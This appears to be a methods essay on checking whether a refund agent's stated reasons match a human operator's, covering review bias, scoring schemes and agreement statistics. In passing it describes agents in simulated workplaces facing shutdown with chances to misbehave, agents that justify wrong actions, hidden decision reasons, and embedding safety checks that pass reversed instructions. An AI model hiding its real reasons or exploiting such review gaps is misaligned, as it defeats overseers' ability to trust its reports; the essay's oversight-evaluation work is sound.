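In software teams, a coding agent often submits its changes with a written explanation, and the reviewer reads both together before recording any judgement of the code. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) call the result "rationale-anchored review", in which the reviewer confirms that the code does what the agent said it was meant to do, rather than evaluating it independently. They argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would do this.

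They used the functional resonance analysis method, which treats work as linked activities, to examine how ordinary variation in each activity could combine to cause harm. They applied it to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They also describe a pattern that builds up over months, as the agent's own tests and documentation become part of the standard reviewers use to judge its next change. Something similar could happen at the shop if staff wrote new refund guidelines by copying the agent's better rationales.

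Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and didn't observe any reviewers, and they say that measuring how severe the anchoring is would take data only the developers have. Their argument is best read as a hypothesis, which the labelling experiment makes more plausible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce.

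A reviewer can't write their own version of every change, so they need a shorter way to record their judgement before seeing the agent's. Before opening the agent's summary, the reviewer could read the task and note which files a good change would modify, what it must not break, and why. Those notes are enough to compare with the agent's reasons.

### How well operators know their own reasons

The operator's written reason is also a report, and it may be wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises the classic evidence. In an experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly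 swapped the chosen one for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and gave detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made. This became known as choice blindness.

Wu tried the same trick on 50 people comparing answers from an AI. Four times per person, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a passable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

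These participants may have noticed more than they reported. In Wu's study, 40% showed some form of awareness, and some of the explanations fitted the original choice rather than the swapped one. The participants were also unfamiliar with the subject and had no reason to distrust the page. Even so, an operator who relies on memory could easily mistake the agent's reason for their own an hour later. The form therefore locks at step 3, and the software shows both sets of reasons at step 4.

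The main reply to Nisbett and Wilson is much more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, which differed on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. The participants then rated how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers worked out from the choices how much weight each person had given each attribute, and compared these weights with the ratings. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

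People might have inferred their weights from their own choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of a person's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about that person's weights. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, which suggests some real introspection. People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had looked at only one.

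These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nobody in the stocking experiment thought of position as a possible reason, whereas people choosing between homes were given a list of attributes to weigh. A refund decision is more like the choice between homes, since the file lists the date, the damage and the price. But Morris and colleagues asked people how they weighed attributes across 100 choices, which is easier than giving the reason for one choice. An operator may be right that lateness usually matters most to them and still be wrong about why they refused a refund for this pair of headphones.

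The shop can run a rough version of their check on its operator. If, according to the notes, lateness decides most refusals, but the operator approves nearly every late return under £20, price matters more than the notes indicate.

The operator may misreport their own judgement, so any single mismatch may be the operator's error. Unless this misreporting changed between the two months, it is a weaker explanation for the fall to 65%, as are requests with two good reasons.

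### Free text, a fixed list or a ranking

Free text lets the operator record a reason nobody foresaw, but it gives the scorer more wording to interpret. A fixed list is faster to fill in and far easier to score, but it suggests answers. An operator who sees "customer history" on the screen may tick it without having thought of it, and that tick would then count as a match with an agent that cites customer history. The labelling experiment gives some indication of how much the screen can influence answers. All five workers agreed with one of GPT-4's suggested themes 8% of the time when working alone and 38% of the time when the screen had already highlighted it.

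A ranking shows which reason the operator thinks is most important, while a paragraph or a set of ticks may not. But it forces the operator to order reasons that may be equally good. For the cracked kettle, the operator would have to put either damage or timing first, and if the agent chose the other order, they would appear to disagree.

On a workable form, the operator writes a sentence or two giving their reasons, then picks the main reason from a list that includes "other" and marks any further reason that would have been enough by itself. Writing before seeing the list limits its influence on the operator's answer. The extra marks let the scorer separately count cases where more than one reason was sufficient.

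The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares "why did you do X?" with "why did you do X instead of Y?" for agents built from explicit beliefs and goals. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to get coffee. A full explanation of why it did so has six parts, but the explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's has only two: it had a card, and it preferred to use its own. Asking "why deny instead of escalate?" should similarly draw out the fact that decided a refund request. The operator and the agent must answer the same question, or the scorer will find differences that come only from the wording.

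### Which requests to judge, and what it costs

A random sample gives every request the same chance of selection, so its agreement rate is a fair estimate of the rate for the whole month. But it contains few of the requests where a bad reason would do the most harm. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 requests in the first month and calls 200 of them risky because the item is expensive or the account is new. A random sample of 200 requests would include only about 20 risky ones. The operator could instead judge 100 risky requests and 100 ordinary ones, chosen at random from each group.

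| Group (illustrative) | Requests in the month | Judged | Same decision | Same decision and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 200 | 100 | 72 | 36 |
| Ordinary | 1,800 | 100 | 92 | 76 |

Adding the rows together gives the wrong answer for the month, because half the sample is risky while only a tenth of the month's requests are. It would put outcome agreement at 82% (164 of 200) and rationale match at 68% (112 of 164). To correct this, each judged request should be weighted by the number of requests it represents, which is 200/100 = 2 for a risky request and 1,800/100 = 18 for an ordinary one.

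- Outcome agreement is (72 × 2 + 92 × 18) / 2,000 = 90%.
- Rationale match is (36 × 2 + 76 × 18) / (72 × 2 + 92 × 18) = 1,440 / 1,800 = 80%.

These rates are the same as in the simple random sample, but the operator now also knows that the agent's reasons match only 50% of the time on risky requests. The weighted overall rate is less certain, though, because one more matching reason among the ordinary requests raises it by a whole percentage point, compared with about half a point in the simple sample.

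The shop should define "risky" by facts known before the agent decides, such as price or the age of the account. If it used the agent's answer instead, the operator could infer that answer from which cases were chosen. Hand-picked requests, such as those behind complaints, are useful for finding problems but shouldn't count toward the rate, because nobody knows how many other requests each one represents.

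At three minutes a request, 200 requests take ten hours. Spread over four weeks, that is 50 requests and two and a half hours a week. Letting the operator read the agent's answer first and approve it may not save time. The workers in the labelling experiment took 54 seconds per excerpt on their own and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. Part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, but the suggestions didn't make the workers faster.

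## Scoring one rationale against the operator's reasons

Once the form has locked, the scorer compares the agent's explanation of the decision with the operator's. The simplest method is to check only whether the two main reasons match, which is how the 80% and 65% in the refund example were calculated. This is quick, but an agent that shares only one of the operator's three reasons can get the same result as an agent that shares all three. For a fuller score, the scorer splits both explanations into atomic reasons, pairs them up and marks each pair.

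### Splitting the explanations

How finely the scorer splits an explanation affects the result. "The kettle arrived cracked" is one reason, but a scorer could split it into "the kettle is cracked" and "the crack was there on arrival". That would lengthen the agent's list of reasons without any change to its explanation. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) makes this point about FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy that can give the same text a different score when the splitting method changes. Splitting can also add claims the writer never made or omit some that they did.

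According to *DecMetrics* (2025), the items in a good split together cover everything in the original, are each supported by it, and don't repeat one another. Repetition can inflate a score. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a model that writes a biography of Joe Biden, repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and earns perfect precision. *Core* therefore counts only claims that are unique and informative. By that test, "the customer asked for a refund" should not count, since it is true of every request.

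Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to split their experts' comments. They told it to keep specific points that the evidence supports, merge duplicates and drop vague remarks, and they found the results faithful in the 93 cases they read. They kept only faults because their experts were criticising pieces of writing, but a shop scoring refund decisions should also keep the reasons in the customer's favour. The scorer should split each explanation before seeing the other, because a scorer who has seen both may split them in a way that makes them match.

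### Marking one refund

Suppose a kettle arrives cracked, and the operator and the agent both approve a refund. The operator recorded three reasons: the kettle arrived cracked, the customer wrote within the return window, and the courier noted a crushed box. The agent gave five reasons, in order of importance. The marks are illustrative.

| Agent's reason | Operator's matching reason | Mark |
|---|---|---|
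| 1. The kettle arrived cracked | The kettle arrived cracked | 1 |
| 2. The customer has shopped here for years | None | 0 |
| 3. The customer wrote promptly | The customer wrote within the return window | 0.5 |
| 4. The refund is small | None | 0 |
| 5. The customer was polite | None | 0 |

"Wrote promptly" gets only half credit because it mentions timing but not the deadline, which is what matters under the policy. Nothing in the agent's list corresponds to the courier's note.

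The marks add up to 1.5. Recall is this total divided by the number of the operator's reasons, and precision is the total divided by the number of the agent's reasons. F1 combines the two and is closer to the lower one.

- Recall = 1.5 / 3 = 0.50
- Precision = 1.5 / 5 = 0.30
- F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.30 / (0.50 + 0.30) = 0.375

Low recall means the agent leaves out things the operator cares about. Low precision means it cites things the operator didn't mention. Low precision may be more worrying, because an agent that really gives weight to politeness might refuse a rude customer whose kettle is just as cracked.

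Wang and colleagues mark the model's reason against the human one on a five-step scale. A reason that fully covers the human one, including its key conditions, gets 1. One that misses only minor details gets 0.75, a related reason that lacks important parts gets 0.5, and one that barely touches the point gets 0.25. A reason that is absent, contradictory or too vague to locate the problem gets 0. They instruct the scorer to prefer the lower mark when in doubt.

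The scorer should use the complete pairing of the agent's reasons with the operator's that has the highest total score. It is usually obvious which reasons belong together, but pairing the closest ones first can give a lower total. Suppose the agent's first reason would score 1 against the operator's note about damage and 0.75 against the note about the courier, while its second would score 0.75 against the damage note and 0 against the courier note. Pairing the perfect match first leaves the second reason with the courier note, for a total of 1. Pairing the first reason with the courier note and the second with the damage note gives 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5.

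### The Rationale Consistency measure

Wang and colleagues call their measure Rationale Consistency. It is recall under the best one-to-one pairing, averaged over cases:

S = the largest value of Σ sᵢⱼ that any one-to-one pairing can reach

Rationale Consistency = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / hₖ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the mark for human reason i against model reason j, N is the number of cases, Sₖ is the best total for case k, and hₖ is the number of human reasons in that case. The kettle case scores 1.5 / 3 = 0.50. Every case counts equally, however many reasons it has. If an agent recovers the only reason in one case and none of the four in another, its average is 0.50, although it has recovered one of the five reasons.

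The one-to-one rule stops an agent from scoring well with a single broad reason. For example, "The condition, the timing and the paperwork all support a refund" touches on all three of the operator's reasons. If the scorer could match it to all three at 0.5 each, recall would be 0.50 from that sentence alone. Under the rule, the scorer can match it only once, so recall is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17.

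An agent could get around this by listing twenty narrow reasons, some of which would probably match. In testing, Wang and colleagues therefore had every model list the same number of reasons, such as five. The experts listed between three and seven reasons, with an average of 4.4, so a model limited to five could not fully match the longest lists.

If the shop's agent must always give exactly five reasons, precision is the same total used for recall, divided by five, so it adds nothing to recall on any one request. An agent with only two reasons would also have to invent three more. A limit of "up to five" still prevents very long lists, and precision then falls if the agent pads its list.

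To check the measure, Wang and colleagues scored the same models with both Qwen-Plus and the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The results were nearly identical, with an R² of 0.983, where 1 would mean that one scorer's figures perfectly predict the other's. They also compared model rankings on two test sets with different subjects and human annotators. The rankings were similar, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.85, but some models changed position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rose to first place in creative writing.

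The result shows that the choice between these two scorers hardly matters, but both could still be wrong. If both models accept "wrote promptly" as a full match for "wrote within the return window", their scores will be too high by the same amount and the R² will still be high. The comparison also uses each model's average, in which a lenient mark on one case can cancel a harsh mark on another. Only careful human marks on the same pairs could show whether the scorers are right.

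Even the most advanced of the 19 models scored only about 0.4, though current models may do better. We could interpret that score better if we knew how many of the listed reasons a second expert would recover. Some of the lists combined comments from three evaluators, so one careful person might miss several points too. People don't fully agree even when they only have to mark passages in a shared text. In the datasets that DeYoung and colleagues collected, the average F1 between individual annotators and the majority ranged from 0.62 to 0.87.

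The measure is more convincing as a way to compare models. o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. In the example with two sets of advertisements, one of the expert's reasons was a fault in the winning set, which left out the required idea of playing in advance. o3 acknowledged that fault and earned credit for it. A refund form could ask both the agent and the operator for the strongest reason against their decision, since two people who approve the same refund may have very different doubts.

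### Giving credit for order

Recall, precision and F1 ignore the order of the reasons. The agent could put the crack in the kettle last and politeness first without changing any of them. Average precision does take order into account, and it is the score that Wang and colleagues used for reasons when they trained their judges:

Average precision = Σ (precision among the first k reasons, for each k where reason k has a match) / number of human reasons

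In the kettle example, the agent's first and third reasons match the operator's. Precision is 1/1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third, because two of the first three reasons match. Average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.56. If the agent had put the same two reasons fourth and fifth, precision at those points would be 1/4 and 2/5, and average precision would fall to (0.25 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.22, while recall would still be 0.50.

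The formula treats each reason as either matched or unmatched, so "wrote promptly" counts in full here. That is why average precision can be higher than recall. A shop that wants to keep the half marks could use them to calculate precision at each point, but it should then do so every month.

Average precision also doesn't depend on how the operator ranked the reasons. It is higher when any of the operator's reasons appear near the top of the agent's list, even if the two disagree on which is most important. If the agent swapped its first and third reasons, average precision would still be 0.56, but the main reasons would no longer match. The shop therefore still needs the yes-or-no comparison of main reasons.

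### Contradictions and reasons the operator didn't list

On Wang and colleagues' scale, a contradiction scores 0, the same as an omission. In one of their fact-checking examples, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 for praising a piece of unsupported speculation that the human list had criticised.

These are different problems for an operator. If the operator writes that a return was late and the agent writes that it was on time, one of them has the date wrong, and the operator can check the order file to see which. The scorer should give the pair 0 and flag it as a contradiction. It should not subtract marks, because a contradiction could then cancel a match, and a total of 0.5 could mean either half a match or one and a half matches with a contradiction.

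The operator and the agent can cite the same fact but disagree about what it means. For example, both may mention that a customer has made many purchases and many returns, which the operator sees as possible abuse and the agent sees as a sign of a loyal customer who deserves some flexibility. A scorer who compares only the facts would record a match, so each atomic reason should include its direction, such as "returns a lot, which counts against a refund".

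Precision penalises an agent for giving a good reason that the operator left out. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, took 14,489 diagnostic cases from published medical reports and extracted the clinicians' reasons for each diagnosis. A report may leave out sound reasons, so a model that gives an extra one hasn't necessarily made a mistake. They therefore measured only recall, using a language model to check whether each of the clinicians' reasons appeared in the tested model's reasoning.

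One case involved a liver transplant recipient with psychotic symptoms and Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. The clinicians gave three reasons for diagnosing schizophrenia: the copper disease showed no sign of returning, the level of an anti-rejection drug didn't fit with that drug being the cause, and they found no other medical or drug-related cause. A small Llama model mentioned only the copper evidence, so it scored 1/3, and it wrongly attributed the symptoms to the transplant. After training on similar cases, it gave all three reasons and the correct diagnosis.

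DeepSeek-R1 recovered 64% of the clinicians' reasons on average. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.4 from Wang and colleagues, because Wu and colleagues searched the whole chain of thought and didn't limit its length. A model that considers every possible diagnosis at length will mention more of the clinicians' reasons, even if those reasons didn't influence its answer.

The shop can keep precision as a measure and ask the operator about the unmatched reasons after the answer is open. Suppose the operator accepts the small refund as a fair consideration but rejects customer history and politeness. The shop can then report a precision of 0.30 for matches alone, and 2.5 / 5 = 0.50 when it also counts reasons the operator later accepted. It should always report both, because the second figure depends partly on the operator's endorsement, and therefore on how persuasively the agent writes.

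### Other ways to compare reasons

Word overlap is the oldest of the alternatives. DeYoung and colleagues divide the number of words that two passages share by the number that appear in either, and count a match when the result is above 0.5. This worked for their benchmark because the model and the annotators marked passages in the same document, but it fails when people write freely. "Arrived cracked" and "broken in transit" share no words and score 0, while "the return window has closed" and "the return window has not closed" share five of six words and score 0.83.

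Embeddings are meant to solve the first of these problems. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Software then compares the lists and gives a similarity score, where 1 means identical. Negation still causes errors. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave a tie. The models did better across a larger dataset. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the models put the negation closer in about 23% of cases, which is still too many for a scorer.

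*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a working safety check that used embeddings to detect when rewriting an instruction had changed its meaning. The check was supposed to raise an alarm if similarity fell below 0.60. It passed all 15 faithful rewrites, but it also passed all 56 that changed the meaning. One of those turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.9608.

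People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they rewrite nearly all of it when they paraphrase. In Frias's test material, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original and full paraphrases only about 0.06. An embedding that responds strongly to wording will therefore score the reversal higher. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equal word overlap, though, the two strongest of nine set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher score 79–90% of the time. But no single cut-off worked well, and a correction for word overlap that reached 75% accuracy on one set of texts fell to 53% on another, close to guessing. The study is small, with ten pairs in each category and one annotator. Embeddings might help a scorer find likely pairs in long lists, but the marks should come from something else.

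A judge can also score a rationale by answering yes-or-no questions about it, without matching it to the operator's reasons. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in 35 simulated workplaces where they faced a threat, such as a planned shutdown, and had an opportunity to misbehave. A language model then read each agent's chain of thought and judged whether the agent noticed the threat, whether it noticed the opportunity, whether it recognised that taking the opportunity would be wrong, and whether it explicitly justified its choice. On 105 responses, this judge agreed fairly well with a human expert about the reasoning (kappa of 0.68), though it sometimes mistook a plain summary of the facts for a justification.

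A shop could ask whether the agent mentioned the return window, checked the damage and cited the right clause. Such questions are easy to apply and stay the same from month to month, but they only detect what their author expected. If none of them covers the age of the account, an agent that has started refusing new customers could still get full marks as long as it also mentions the return window. The questions Zhang and colleagues use also test only for the presence of reasoning, regardless of its quality. An agent that fully understands the situation, admits that an action is wrong and explains why it will do it anyway gets a "yes" to all four.

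The operator could also rate the whole rationale. This is fast and lets the operator credit good reasons that weren't on the list, but an overall rating may add little information beyond outcome agreement. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored both the diagnoses and the reasoning of ten models against an expert panel's answers. In 3,033 combinations of case and model, the two scores never differed by three points or more. The paper presents this as evidence that the models weren't relying on superficial patterns. But the same result could appear if the scorers were more generous to the reasoning behind a correct diagnosis.

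Separate ratings for different qualities may help. In *MedGuideX* (2026), physicians compared pairs of anonymous responses, shown in random order, on use of evidence, validity of reasoning, completeness and clarity. The study also measured recall of clinicians' reasons. Its 9-billion-parameter model scored 62.77% and GPT-5 scored 50.78%. In the physicians' ratings, the smaller model's largest advantages were in completeness and use of evidence, so the ratings and recall scores agree in this case. Unlike these physicians, the operator knows whose reasons they are rating and has already made their own decision.

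### When the rules allow several decisions

All of these methods except the yes-or-no questions compare the agent with a person's judgement. O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, argue in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) that this is the wrong target when written rules govern the decision. They say the rules for online communities often allow a moderator either to remove a post or to leave it up. An agreement score counts a model as wrong if it chooses differently from the moderator, even when the rules allow both choices. The ambiguous return requests that Borkakoty and colleagues built raise the same problem.

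They propose to check whether each decision follows from the rules. A model acting as auditor receives the post, the rules, past precedents and the decision. It sets out an argument, cites a rule and considers whether the rules would also support the opposite decision. Then it assigns one of three levels:

- Robustly defensible: a rule clearly authorises the decision.
- Plausibly defensible: the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
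- Indefensible: no rule supports it, or the argument depends on ideas that the rules don't contain.

The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions that are robustly or plausibly defensible. The Ambiguity Index is the share where the opposite decision also has support.

| Measure | Random sample (26,902 decisions) | Sample with more disputed cases (19,899) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with moderators (F1) | 45.7% | 54.3% |
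| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |

O'Herlihy and Català emphasise the gap of 33 to 46.6 percentage points between the first two rows. They also report that the model's decision was defensible for about 80% of the posts that it left up but moderators removed.

The gap arises partly because the two measures count different decisions. F1 leaves out cases where the model and the moderator both keep a post up, while the Defensibility Index counts every decision. The sample with more disputed cases contains 6,760 disagreements, so the model and the moderators agreed about 66% of the time. Using this agreement rate in place of F1 reduces the gap from 33 points to about 21.

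The audit also does not show that most disagreements are between two permissible decisions. In that sample, the auditor found support for the opposite decision in about 4,955 cases (24.9%), but it upheld the model in 5,449 of the disagreements. So in at least 494 of them, it upheld the model and found no support for the moderator. O'Herlihy and Català say that moderators sometimes apply context that nobody has written down. A refund operator does this too, so an agent that follows only the written policy misses part of the judgement it should follow.

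It is also unclear how independent the auditor was. The appendix describes a calibration on the same sample in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both the moderator and the auditor. If the auditor simply favoured the first model's decisions, the Defensibility Index would be high, as it was, but the paper argues that it would be low. A comparison with human ratings is better evidence. It gave a correlation of 0.66 but covered only 30 cases.

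The auditor's verdicts can also change from run to run. When the researchers ran the auditor 1,000 times on each of 100 disputed cases, it judged 44 indefensible in more than 10% but less than 90% of runs. In a separate test with misleading justifications, the safeguards missed 29.9% of 77 decisions with false grounds.

The strongest result is that more detailed rules reduced ambiguity. O'Herlihy and Català audited 37,286 decisions from the AskReddit community three times, first with only the rules' titles, then with short descriptions added, and finally with the full text, including examples and exceptions. The Ambiguity Index fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then to 7.4%, while the Defensibility Index rose only slightly, from 97.4% to 98.1%. The posts, decisions and auditor were the same each time, so the change must have come from the rules. A shop with many defensible disagreements could probably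 remove some of them by writing a clearer policy.

Auditing for defensibility does not reveal hidden reasons, because the audit checks whether the decision can be justified, not why the agent made it. If the agent refuses the late return of the headphones because the customer returns a lot, an auditor can still pass the refusal because the return window had closed.

The shop could instead check whether the agent's stated reason follows from the policy. If the policy doesn't cover how often a customer returns things, the headphones rationale would fail, even though the refusal is defensible. This check could also catch errors that the operator and the agent share, which no measure of agreement can find. In about 6% of the Reddit cases, the moderators and the model made the same decision, but the auditor found no basis for it in the rules. When the agent gives a reason that the operator didn't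 record, the check shows whether the policy supports it. The operator may still want to reject a reason that passes, since the policy can allow a consideration that the operator would never give any weight.

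## Turning scores into an agreement rate with known error

The rationale match for the shop's scored requests in the first month is 80%. Whether that is good depends on how often reasons would match by chance, how consistent the operator is, how accurate the scorer is and how many independent requests the sample contains.

### Keeping reasons and outcomes apart

The shop should report rationale match separately for requests where the operator and the agent made the same decision and requests where they didn't. A single figure would mix hidden differences, like the headphones, with open disagreements, like the jacket. Suppose that in the first month the main reasons matched on 144 of the 180 requests with the same decision, or 80%, and on 5 of the 20 with different decisions, or 25% (all figures for the shop are illustrative). Pooling the two groups would give 149 of 200, or 74.5%, and hide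 the difference between them.

Averaging outcome agreement and rationale match into one score can hide a fall in one behind a rise in the other. For example, outcome agreement could rise from 90% to 98% while rationale match fell from 80% to 72%, and the average would stay at 85%.

Rationale match isn't sufficient on its own either, because it covers only the requests on which the decisions agreed. If the agent changed its decision on only the 36 requests where its reason differed from the operator's, rationale match would rise from 80% to 100% (144 of 144) while outcome agreement fell from 90% to 72%.

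Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven models as judges that choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. They scored the explanation only when the choice was right. On a set of hard items, GPT-4o-mini gave a sound explanation for 75.0% of its correct choices, not far below the 85.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-4o-mini made far fewer correct choices, so it was right with a sound explanation on only 20.3% of all items, against 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The refund agent was right with a sound explanation in 144 of 200 cases, or 72%. This percentage is a useful addition to the monthly figures, but a fall in it could come from the decisions or from the reasons.

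### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who picked reasons without reading the file would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Suppose the form offers three main reasons, and the operator and the agent each choose the item's condition in 60% of the 180 requests, the timing in 30% and the customer's history in 10%. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick condition in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of requests, timing in 9% and history in 1%, which gives a chance agreement of 46%.

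Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.63

Agreement between the agent's reasons and the operator's judgement is therefore 63% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If the agent and operator use a reason at different rates, chance agreement on it is the product of those rates.

If both sides instead cite condition in 90% of requests and each of the other two reasons in 5%, chance agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815, and the same 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of about −0.08.

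An agreement of 80% gets a negative kappa here because it is the lowest agreement possible at these rates. Each side cites a reason other than condition in 18 of the 180 requests, so they can disagree on 36 at most. They disagree on all 36 only if each side cites condition whenever the other cites something else. All 144 matches are then about condition, and the two sides never agree that timing or history decided a request, so an operator who worries that the agent is misusing customer history should take the negative kappa seriously.

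Kappa can also be low when raters agree on nearly every item. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first and on all 14 for the second. For the first attribute, nearly all the scores were the same, so one differing score was enough to remove any agreement beyond chance. For the second, every score was identical, which makes the formula divide zero by zero, so the 0.00 is set by convention and does not measure agreement.

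### Kappa or AC1

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 to avoid it. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula:

Chance agreement = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (K − 1)

K is the number of reasons, and pₖ is the average rate at which the two sides use reason k. With rates of 90%, 5% and 5%, chance agreement is (0.09 + 0.0475 + 0.0475) / 2 = 0.0925, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.0925) / 0.9075 = 0.78.

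| | Rates of 60%, 30%, 10% | Rates of 90%, 5%, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.46 | 0.815 |
| Kappa | 0.63 | −0.08 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.27 | 0.0925 |
| AC1 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

As the reasons become more concentrated in one category, kappa's chance term rises and AC1's falls. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes the dispute. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if raters had made every one at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach on any measure when the subjects are much alike. On their view, a month in which nearly every request is about damage provides little evidence that the agent can tell damage from anything else.

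The best experimental case against kappa comes from Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could estimate how much agreement came from guessing. They then resampled the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings and compared seven measures with the true reliability. Percentage agreement predicted it best (r² of 0.84), followed by AC1 (0.72), while kappa had an r² of only 0.31. On average, kappa underestimated reliability by about 31 points, while percentage agreement overestimated it by 13 points and AC1 by 4.

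This is a serious result, but it doesn't settle the matter for refunds. Zhao and colleagues define true reliability as percentage agreement minus the agreement due to guessing, so it's unsurprising that percentage agreement tracks true reliability closely. A refund may also have two good main reasons, unlike a bar, which has one correct length.

AC1 has a worse problem for this purpose, because it can be high even when both sides choose at random. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, simulated annotators who chose labels at random, regardless of the item. When each label applied 20% or 80% of the time, AC1 averaged about 0.53, while a kappa-type measure stayed near zero. At the shop's lopsided rates, two sides that picked reasons at random would agree 81.5% of the time, for an AC1 of 0.80, which is slightly higher than the agent's 0.78.

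Kappa is therefore the better main figure for the refund agent, because the operator wants to know whether the agent's reasons vary with the request as the operator's do. The shop should report it with the raw 80% and a count of matches for each reason, since a low kappa may only mean that the month's requests were all alike. Menzner and Leidner also advise choosing the measure before seeing the results. Otherwise, a shop that switched from kappa to AC1 in a bad month would appear to improve.

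Verbal labels for agreement scores add little. On the commonly used Landis and Koch scale, a kappa of 0.63 counts as "substantial", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the scale doesn't apply to AC1.

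### Sets of reasons

Kappa needs one main reason from each side. When both give several, the shop can use Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any measure of distance between two sets:

Alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average distance between the operator's and the agent's reasons for the same request. Expected disagreement is the average distance between sets of reasons drawn at random from the whole sample. If these are 0.30 and 0.60, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. Alpha can also be calculated with missing judgements, which helps when several operators have each judged only some of the requests.

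The choice of distance can greatly change the measured disagreement. In the cracked kettle example, if "wrote promptly" counts as timing, the operator cited damage, timing and the courier's note, while the agent cited damage, timing, history, price and politeness. Jaccard distance counts only the six reasons that at least one side cited. They share two of these, so the distance is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. Hamming distance is the share of all reasons on the form that one side ticked and the other didn't. Four reasons differ, so the distance is 0.40 on a form with ten reasons and 0.10 on a form with forty. Adding reasons that nobody uses therefore inflates Hamming agreement. MASI adds a penalty to the Jaccard distance. The penalty is smaller when one set of reasons contains the other than when each set includes a reason the other lacks.

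Menzner and Leidner work through an example in which three annotators marked four news sentences for 31 types of bias. Raw Hamming agreement was 0.91. A measure almost identical to alpha with Hamming distance gave 0.23, and AC1 gave 0.90. The annotators never used 20 of the 31 types. Removing those left the alpha-type measure at 0.23 but cut AC1 to 0.65.

Hamming distance makes sense if the operator considers every reason on the form and leaves one blank only after judging that it doesn't apply, as an engineer does with faults on an inspection sheet. Jaccard or MASI is the better choice for refund reasons, because an operator who leaves politeness blank when approving a refund for a cracked kettle hasn't decided that it's irrelevant.

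### The human ceiling

Suppose the operator judges some old requests again without seeing the earlier notes and, when reaching the same decision, gives the same main reason 85% of the time. Researchers often call a figure like this the human ceiling. The operator should compare the agent's 80% with 85% rather than 100%, because even a perfect copy of the operator would match the notes only 85% of the time.

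The agent could score above 85%, depending on how the operator's inconsistency is spread across requests. Suppose the operator has a usual reason for every request, gives it 92% of the time and otherwise writes something different each time. The repeat rate is about 85% (0.92²), but an agent that always gives the usual reason will match 92% of the time. If the operator instead always gives the same reason on 70% of requests and is equally likely to give either of two reasons on the other 30%, the repeat rate is again 85% (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5). No agent could beat that rate, because nobody can predict which of the two reasons the operator will write.

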